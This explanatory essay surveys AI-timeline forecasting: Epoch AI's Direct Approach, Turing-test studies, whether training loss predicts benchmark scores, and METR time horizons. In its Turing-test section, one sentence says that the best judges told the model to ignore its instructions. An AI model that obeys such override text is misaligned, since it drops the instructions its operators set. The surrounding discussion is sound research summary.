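The revised version gives a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 91 percent chance by 2100. Most of the probability falls early because spending is still growing fast and algorithms are still improving fast. Simulations that don't reach transformative AI by the early 2030s can take decades longer, because spending and algorithmic progress then approach their limits. The model's 90th percentile is 2084.

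Epoch AI's main revisions came in October 2023, when it raised its estimates of how fast algorithms improve and training budgets grow. It had assumed that budgets would grow by 34 to 91 percent a year, based on the very largest training runs. It switched to the trend for all significant runs, which it gave as 146 to 246 percent. These figures may be multipliers of 1.46 to 2.46 written as percentages, since Epoch AI puts growth between 2015 and 2022 at 26 to 151 percent. Training costs have since grown even faster, at about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also added the 5/7 adjustment in July 2023, and in January 2024 it stopped assuming that transformative AI would arrive this century, which on its own would make the median later.

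As with Cotra's report, the date moved mainly because the forecasters had underestimated growth. None of these revisions came from new evidence about what a model can do at a given loss.

Epoch AI describes the model as showing what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, and says the outputs are not its authors' overall views. Barnett's own estimate was more cautious. In his 2023 essay for Epoch AI on a compute-based framework, he gave transformative AI a 47 percent chance of arriving before 2043.

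### Other people's inputs

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2023 model with predictions from a 2022 tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and 89 experts. They had predicted future spending on the largest AI experiment and progress in the efficiency of image-labelling programs. The institute kept Epoch AI's other inputs.

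| | Epoch AI's 2023 inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training budgets | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |

Growth in spending affected the dates most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The tournament's participants were badly wrong about spending. Some argued that training costs had stalled at around $10 million and that companies would soon stop spending so much.

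The last two rows show a disagreement that growth rates can't explain. Even with the superforecasters' slow growth rates, the model gives a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the superforecasters gave 3.75 percent. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because the tournament asked about a year in which world output rises by more than 15 percent. A model could write papers as well as a scientist without causing that much growth. But many of the forecasters must also have doubted that enough compute would produce such growth, and their skill at predicting other events doesn't show whether that doubt was justified.

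Convergence Analysis tested the inputs that came from Epoch AI's poll. Starting from a median of 2033, it found:

- Requiring text ten times as long moved the median to 2057.
- Narrowing the slowdown factor from an interval of 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved it to 2039.
- Assuming that experts are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076.

Changes in the other direction made little difference, since the model already assumes that 10^25 FLOP wasn't enough.

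### Sempere's review

The forecaster Nuño Sempere reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and recommended publishing it. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) called the approach elegant and wondered why the reports Open Philanthropy had commissioned hadn't used it. He summed up the result as a forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI, which holds only if scaling laws continue and the paper's simplifying assumptions don't introduce too much error.

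Sempere expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling laws would continue. He noted that the Chinchilla equation has four adjustable constants plus the irreducible loss, enough to fit many curves. He also wondered whether it makes sense to treat new scientific discoveries as samples from a process with fixed statistics. A model learns from existing papers, and a discovery may be unlike any of them.

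The slowdown factor annoyed him most, since people who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it. He thought it more likely that judges sometimes mistake a sign of a machine for a sign of a human. He also pointed out that a model's mistakes may be rare and obvious, like the misshapen hands in early AI pictures. A judge might then read for a long time without learning anything and become certain from a single sentence. The formula gives the average number of tokens, which may be a poor guide to whether a particular paper contains such a mistake.

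Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They call their estimate highly speculative. They are even less sure of the required length than of the scaling law, because for many tasks they can rely only on intuition.

### What short Turing tests show

Researchers have since run many experiments in which people try to tell language models from humans. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. A system that imitated people perfectly would be chosen half the time. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a study with 15-minute conversations. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), judges had no time limit and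 took 14 minutes on average.

| System | Time | Judges who took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
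| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 3% |

The persona instructions were to write like a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without further training, so the model's training loss was the same with and without them. Loss on ordinary text therefore isn't enough to predict how well a model passes for human. A defender of the Direct Approach could answer that the method concerns models trained only to imitate, whereas developers also train chatbots to be helpful and to sound like assistants.

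GPT-4.5's 73 percent is a problem for the slowdown factor. A judge who draws the right conclusions slowly may do no better than chance, but shouldn't do worse. These judges picked the machine over the real person nearly three times out of four, which fits Sempere's suggestion that people take some of the evidence to mean the opposite of what it does. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare what they read with their own idea of how humans and machines write, and that a model can match their idea of a human better than a real person does. Some judges took ELIZA for a human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

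The slowdown model also implies that judges should do better with more text, but the evidence is mixed. In the five-minute games, judges who took longer were more accurate against Llama, though there was no clear effect overall. In the 15-minute games, the number of messages made no difference. Temtsin and colleagues also found no effect of duration, but 36 of their 37 judges identified the computer correctly, so any effect would have been hard to detect. Their instructions to GPT-4-Turbo included answering in formal language. Their result differs so much from the others that the language model and its instructions probably matter more than the time limit.

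Judges can also improve. In an earlier online experiment with one conversation at a time, Jones and Bergen (2023, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*) found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the models. The slowdown factor would then vary between judges and be lower for experienced ones. The later study found no consistent effect of such knowledge, but its undergraduates were harder to fool than its online workers, perhaps because the students could ask about campus life.

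All of these tests are very short compared with a scientific paper. The 15-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages of at most 300 characters each, and the AI wrote about half of them. That gives at most about 700 tokens of evidence about the AI, an eighth of an average paper. For a training run the size of Grok 4's and a slowdown of 53, the Direct Approach predicts that an expert would need 1,100 tokens to tell the model from a human by the published constants, or 2,000 by the refit. The method therefore already implies that such a model would pass a 15-minute chat but fail over the length of a paper. Passing the chat is consistent with that prediction, but it is no reason to expect a pass at paper length soon. By the published constants, a model with a limit of 700 tokens would need more than half a million times the compute to reach 5,600, the length of an average paper.

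Chats and papers differ in content as much as in length. Judges in the five-minute study made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent. They mostly based their decisions on writing style and the flow of the conversation, and were often right when they chose the witness who didn't know something as the human. A referee, by contrast, wants to know whether a paper's reasoning is correct. But a judge can set traps in a chat, which a referee can't do with a finished paper. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions.

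Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or several, with expert judges who are rewarded for being right. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires two-hour interviews. Tests like these would show whether judges catch up as the text gets longer, but the judges would have to ask the model to do some science to also test the bridge assumption.

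## Does lower loss predict better performance on tasks?

A Turing test measures how well a model imitates people. Researchers can also measure ability directly by testing models whose loss they know. Moravec had little more than chess ratings to connect computing power with ability, but developers now have scores on hundreds of tests.

A loss curve can date human-level AI only if models with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size, and if we can predict from existing models' task scores what a model with a lower loss will be able to do. Experiments support the first condition fairly well, as long as the models learned from the same text. Predicting abilities at a lower loss has worked for some tasks and failed for others.

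### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did far better. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. GPT-3 models could add and subtract three-digit numbers only once training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they did no better than guessing until about 3×10^23 FLOP.

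Low scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead a forecaster. The largest GPT-3 model still scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training one that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the usual design, which reads in one direction, and scored above chance with about eight times as much compute.

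*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A model with loss L on a token gives the right token a probability of p = e^(−L). If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

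| Loss on each answer token | p | Tokens right out of ten | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.36 | 0.70 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Loss roughly halves between the first two rows, but the score rises only from 0.1 to 2.8 percent, an increase that a 50-question test might not detect. When loss halves again, from 0.22 to 0.11, the score triples without any sudden change inside the model.

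Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models got some right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

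People often care about all-or-nothing scores, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The argument still helps forecasters, though, because anyone who knows how p changes with compute can calculate when the score will rise sharply. But p depends on the loss on the answers to particular questions, which can differ from the average loss on web text. Wei and colleagues had measured the loss on correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks. It was already falling while scores were still near chance, but they pointed out that they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

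Finer scores smooth out some jumps in performance but leave others, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups with very different results. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a Transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers.

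Even a real jump may be preceded by measurable signs. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used a precursor that appears earlier in training to predict when individual runs of small models would acquire an ability. In one set of experiments, Howe made the ability impossible to learn in ten runs. The precursor alone gave a false alarm in all ten, while a stricter rule gave none. These results come from one researcher and small models, but they suggest that other measurements may predict sudden abilities better than average loss does.

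### Equal loss, similar ability

Several experiments from 2026 support the claim about equal loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* compares models of different sizes trained with different methods for stretching a limited supply of text. It plots their average accuracy on five reading and common-sense tests against their loss on held-out text, and all the models fall on a single curve.

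The researchers also found a single curve for questions on mathematics, programming and trivia. The models were too weak to answer these questions, so the researchers measured the loss on the correct answers instead. For these subjects, the experiment therefore shows only that one kind of loss predicts another.

The pattern also appears outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes models trained on particle physics data. Models that reached a lower loss in training were better at filtering out background events after further training on two benchmarks. The physicists warned that this doesn't show loss alone would predict how well a model handles new kinds of physics questions.

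Training the models on the same data matters most. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the training text determines how a model's loss on one collection of text relates to its loss on another, or on a task. Model size, training settings and how the text was divided into tokens made little difference. Even replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a quite different design, had limited effect.

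Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, built a research method on this finding. They plotted accuracy against loss for two versions of the Transformer, in models of up to 134 million parameters, and both versions fell on the same line. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore choose the design with the lower loss and expect it to be at least as capable, without knowing what the new capabilities will be. Lourie and colleagues stress that these capabilities are often impossible to predict. The result is therefore much less useful to a forecaster, who needs to know what they will be.

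The most thorough test of whether equal loss means equal ability is an earlier paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). It found that models of different sizes got much the same scores at the same loss. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, testing them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. The 12 tests, half in English and half in Chinese, covered trivia, common sense, reading, grammar, exams and math word problems.

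On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and word problems in English and Chinese), every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores climbed. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave the correct option, which can rise gradually, and found the same threshold.

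A forecaster who had only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen no improvement in mathematics as loss fell, and could not have told whether improvement would start at 2.2, at 1.9 or never. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with higher losses cannot predict every ability. They add that there may be no further thresholds to find. The figure of 2.2, like the constants in a scaling law, depends on the text and tokens they used.

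### From compute to loss to score

Developers usually forecast a benchmark score by fitting one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls this the traditional approach and notes that the loss is normally measured on the benchmark's own questions.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the method for Llama 3. The benchmark was ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions.

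- Meta trained small models with between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, and fitted a straight line from the logarithm of compute to the loss on the correct answers.
- It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to the share of questions the models got right. For this step it added its older Llama 2 models.
- It used the two curves to predict the score of the largest Llama 3 model, which it trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

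The forecast was only slightly too low, which is impressive given that Llama 3 used 3,800 times the compute of the largest small model. But the loss-to-score curve required less extrapolation, because Meta already had scores from the Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about a fiftieth of Llama 3's compute.

OpenAI made a similar forecast for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It extrapolated the pass rate from models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. The average followed a smooth curve, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

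Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, asked whether the step through loss helps at all. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted an equation that goes straight from compute to the score:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. The researchers fitted the equation to training runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

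| Benchmark | Content | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder science questions | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 5.6 |

The average error across all 12 benchmarks was 2 points. Krajewski and colleagues found an average relative error of 2.0 percent for the direct equation, against 6.4 to 6.7 percent for two versions of the two-step method. Elsewhere they give 4.7 percent for the direct equation, so its advantage may be smaller. They think the two-step method does worse because any error in the predicted loss carries into the predicted score. Loss forecasts based on very small models can be quite uncertain. When Lourie and colleagues repeated one fit with different samples of 128 runs each, their estimates of the irreducible loss varied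 widely.

If loss were a better indicator of ability than compute, forecasts that went through loss should have beaten those made directly from compute, but they did not. However, these models shared one training recipe and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, so compute largely determined their loss, and measuring it separately added little information. The forecasts depended on a record of how similar models had scored on the same test, and no such record exists for a task that every model still fails. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within five points of chance because those scores were too noisy to fit.

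The equation also has no ceiling below 100 percent, so once scores on a benchmark begin to rise, it predicts that enough compute will eventually solve the whole benchmark. That is reasonable for interpolating school science scores, but a forecaster who applied the equation to a scientist's work would be assuming that enough compute can do all of that work, which is what the forecast is supposed to establish.

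### Same loss, different ability

In some recent experiments, lower loss did not predict greater ability, even among models of the same size trained on the same data. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) studies weight decay, a training setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero. The researchers trained copies of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, with different amounts of weight decay, then trained each copy further on reasoning tasks.

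| Weight decay | Loss after first stage | Reasoning after further training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | Worst of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | Noticeably better |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | Noticeably better |

The copy with the lowest loss ended up worst at reasoning. Du and colleagues had limited their claim to models without further training, and cited earlier work in which models of different designs had equal losses but performed differently after further training. This exception matters because companies further train nearly every model they release.

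Changing the training text can have an even larger effect. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on web pages alone instead of a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, scores on general questions still rose predictably with compute, but scores on code and mathematics fell to chance. Meta found that adding GSM8K's training questions near the end of training raised a small Llama 3 model's score on that test by 24 percent, though the largest model gained almost nothing.

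The strongest evidence against general forecasts of task scores comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a smooth relation between loss and average performance. When each task was considered separately, scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

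The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order switched when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web pages. Small differences in the test also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which offered more answer choices.

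The tasks outside the 39 percent may still turn out to be predictable. On the reading test BoolQ, for example, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too close together, but a trend appeared in models with a wider range of losses. This helps reconcile the 39 percent figure with Apple's result. Krajewski and colleagues used one recipe, popular benchmarks and only models that had begun to succeed. They say that forecasts become reliable only above a certain scale, which differs between tasks, so a forecaster has to find that scale for each task.

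### Wrong answers also become more likely

Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which have a particular problem. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced it through five model families and 12 benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the right one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01. The rest goes to text that isn't one of the options, so the model picks the right one. A larger model gives the right option 0.04 and the wrong one 0.05. Its loss on the right option is lower (3.2 instead of 3.9), but it picks the wrong one. This can happen because a model that learns what a plausible answer looks like will raise the probability of every plausible answer.

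To see how often this matters, the researchers measured the correlation between training compute and the score on each question. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when the score was the loss on the right answer. This fell to about 40 percent when the score was the right answer's probability relative to the other options. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The three scoring methods ranked in the same order across most benchmarks and model families.

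Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, which is why the curve for a whole benchmark can look much smoother than the results on individual questions. But a developer can predict loss accurately and still be wrong about the score, because the loss on right answers doesn't measure how much probability the model gives to the wrong ones. A good forecast needs a separate curve for that.

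### What the average leaves out

Many of the tokens that go into a model's average loss are easy to predict. On the Pile, a model with only 125 million parameters predicts the next token correctly 48 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for GPT-J, which has 48 times as many parameters. Since the small model already predicts so many tokens correctly, the larger model's extra ability has to come from a minority of tokens.

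Few of those tokens matter for reasoning. In a hypothetical solution to a mathematics problem, 1,000 tokens long, most words follow from the ones before, and ten tokens decide whether the solution is right. A model that gets each of the ten right with probability 0.5 will solve the problem one time in a thousand. If the probability rises to 0.9, it will succeed 35 percent of the time. The effect on average loss is tiny:

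- Saving on each decisive token: ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59 nats
- Saving on ten of them: 5.9 nats
- Average over 1,000 tokens: 0.006 nats per token

That is less than a third of the 0.02-nat variation in loss that Kaplan and colleagues found between identical runs. If only one document in a hundred contains such reasoning, the reduction in loss shrinks to 0.00006 nats. Predicting commas slightly better could lower a model's average loss by the same amount.

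The Direct Approach's central case allows a gap of 0.0044 nats per token, or 4.4 nats over 1,000 tokens. If the whole gap fell on the example's ten decisive tokens, and a human expert always got them right, the model would get all ten right with probability e^(−4.4), or about 1 percent. We can't rule out this worst case from average loss alone, though some of the gap would surely fall on punctuation and style.

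Loss contains information about a model's ability, but reducing it to one number discards much of that information, so researchers get better forecasts when they use more detailed losses. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard curve based on average loss. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), an accurate fit from loss to benchmark scores required separate losses on more than 200 sets of text.

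### People are worse at prediction than small models

A forecaster could try to avoid these problems by measuring how well people predict text and marking that loss on the curve as the human level. In an early attempt, a 2020 presentation put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and lower is better.) The human figure came from a study in which people rated how natural sentences looked, and its researchers had extrapolated far beyond the weak models they tested.

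*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models at predicting the next token. On a website, people read a passage from the web one token at a time and guessed each next token. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right. GPT-3 got 56 percent on the same collection of text, and a model with 125 million parameters beat every person. Practice didn't help much. Seven people each made over 500 guesses, which took around five hours, and their scores stayed between 26 and 32 percent.

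Some of the gap comes from the format, because people don't think in tokens. Counting only tokens that were complete words narrowed it considerably. An earlier study using a podcast transcript also found a smaller gap. A group of 50 people got 28 percent right, and GPT-2 got 36 percent.

A person can't give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, as a model does, so Shlegeris and colleagues showed people two candidate tokens at a time and asked how likely each was to be the real next token. The human perplexity they estimated from the answers was again worse than that of small GPT-2 models. This result is less certain because people are bad at giving accurate probabilities and could choose from only 11 values. Still, the two experiments together make it very unlikely that people are better than large models at predicting the next token.

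A human level of loss therefore exists, but it is useless as a threshold for human-level AI because models passed it years ago, when they could hardly write a coherent page. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that predicting text is a different task from writing it. A writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to weigh up every way that any author might have continued it, including rare names and facts that a person wouldn't remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may be ahead of people because they have more of this general knowledge, and could still be poor at planning.

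The Direct Approach avoids this mistake because its threshold is matching human writing, which is much harder than predicting it as well as people do. But there is a very wide gap on the loss curve between the point where models overtook human predictors and the point where nobody could tell their writing from a person's. Models reach human ability at one task after another somewhere in that gap, and we can't tell where from the loss alone.

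### How far researchers have tested the link

| Source | Tasks | Compute of largest model, FLOP | Extrapolation in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | ARC Challenge | 3.8×10^25 | 3,800× |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast | HumanEval | Not published | 1,000× |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks | About 4×10^22 | Up to 6.7× |
| Du and colleagues | 12 tests | About 5×10^23 | None: compared models at equal loss |

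The two long extrapolations each concern a single test. Every task in the table has a short answer that a computer can mark, such as a letter, a number or a small program. The largest Llama 3 model already scores 97 percent on ARC Challenge after further training, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

The tested range of loss is small compared with the range the Direct Approach extrapolates over. By the published Chinchilla constants, Meta's forecast covered a fall in reducible loss from about 0.45 nats to 0.13, a factor of 3.5. The Direct Approach's central threshold is lower by another factor of 29, and reaching it would take more than two billion times Llama 3's training compute. That untested range may or may not contain more thresholds like the one at 2.2. No model has yet been transformative, so forecasters have no scores to fit at the low-loss end of the curve.

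## Forecasts that extrapolate task performance

A loss scaling law covers only the first stage of training a language model. Developers have found two powerful ways to improve the model after that stage, and neither changes the loss that the law predicted. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers also let the finished model write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which takes more computing with each use.

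The Chinese developer DeepSeek documented both effects in its 2025 paper on its R1 model. It took a pretrained model and trained it further with reinforcement learning alone. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. When the researchers sampled many answers to each question and kept the most common one, the score reached 86.7 percent. The pretraining loss was the same for all three scores. A forecaster could count the improvement as algorithmic progress, but would need task scores to measure it.

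Some newer forecasts therefore extrapolate what models can do, without going through loss.

### Task length as a measure of ability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed the best-known measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take humans. Kwa, West and colleagues combined two existing task collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new, shorter tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

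METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by timing hired professionals, who have about five years' experience on average and get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length is usually the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since some people gave up or ran out of time after eight hours. But METR thinks its times are probably too long overall, because the hired professionals don't know the project as well as someone who works on it every day.

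METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), tasks that models can do half the time today become 80 percent reliable about two doublings later. The 80 percent horizon is therefore about a quarter of the 50 percent one, which makes b about 1. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the curve gives:

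| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

METR would need many more very short tasks to measure 99 percent horizons, so it doesn't report them. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success wasn't 50 percent on every task of about that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

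### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months and predicted that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.5 doublings from o3's horizon. At seven months each, those doublings would take just under four years, ending in early 2029. But the horizon has grown faster since o3. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 chart shows a horizon of about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the 6.5 doublings from o3 would end in March 2027.

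A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* reported the same rate earlier. It put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year and linked the faster growth since then to reinforcement learning. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and spending on it can no longer grow so fast. METR's latest figures show no slowdown yet.

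The newest horizons are also the least certain. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks, though it had to estimate how long they take people, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these abilities as getting harder to measure. The method of analysis matters more when few tasks are hard enough. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

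A 20 percent error is only about a third of a doubling, so it would move a forecast by little more than a month. A more serious problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much easier step than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A straight line through the horizons of past models can hide such differences, and nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, among tasks that take months.

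The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50 percent horizon of years to decades, and a 90 percent horizon of hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

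### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines nearly 40 benchmarks and doesn't need human timings. It uses the statistical approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of C − D. A model gets a high rating for doing well on benchmarks where other capable models score poorly, so Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never run on the same benchmark.

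The scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's number is about 15 percent higher, which doesn't mean that it is 15 percent more capable. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that phrases such as "ten times better" need a scale with a true zero.

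There is some evidence that the index measures something general. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between models' rankings on different benchmarks is 0.73, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different fields. But good test results don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

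The index poses the same problem for forecasters as loss does, because nobody knows which score corresponds to human-level AI. It is easier to choose a threshold for time horizon, which is measured in units people understand.

### How the AI Futures Project gets a date

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Its model forecasts an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The original version reached a date in three steps:

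- Relate models' time horizons to the effective compute behind them.
- Choose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and work out how much effective compute that requires.
- Project effective compute forward, speeding up its growth as AI takes over more of the research.

The second step needs a judgement, because no experiment shows how long the horizon must be. METR's tasks are cleaner than an engineer's job, which involves other people, unclear goals and knowledge of a large existing program, so a forecaster has reason to require a horizon much longer than an engineer's usual task.

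The exact horizon required has only a modest effect on the forecast date. Suppose an Automated Coder needs an 80 percent horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent horizon is 40 hours, its 80 percent horizon is about 10 hours. That horizon would have to grow 200-fold, or 7.6 doublings, which takes 28 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Requiring three working years instead would add less than six months.

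Small changes in the doubling time make more difference:

- If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the wait falls to 20 months.
- If each takes 10 percent more time, it rises to 39 months.

If doublings keep getting shorter in this way, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for this kind of change. Changing that parameter alone could move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which proposes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33.

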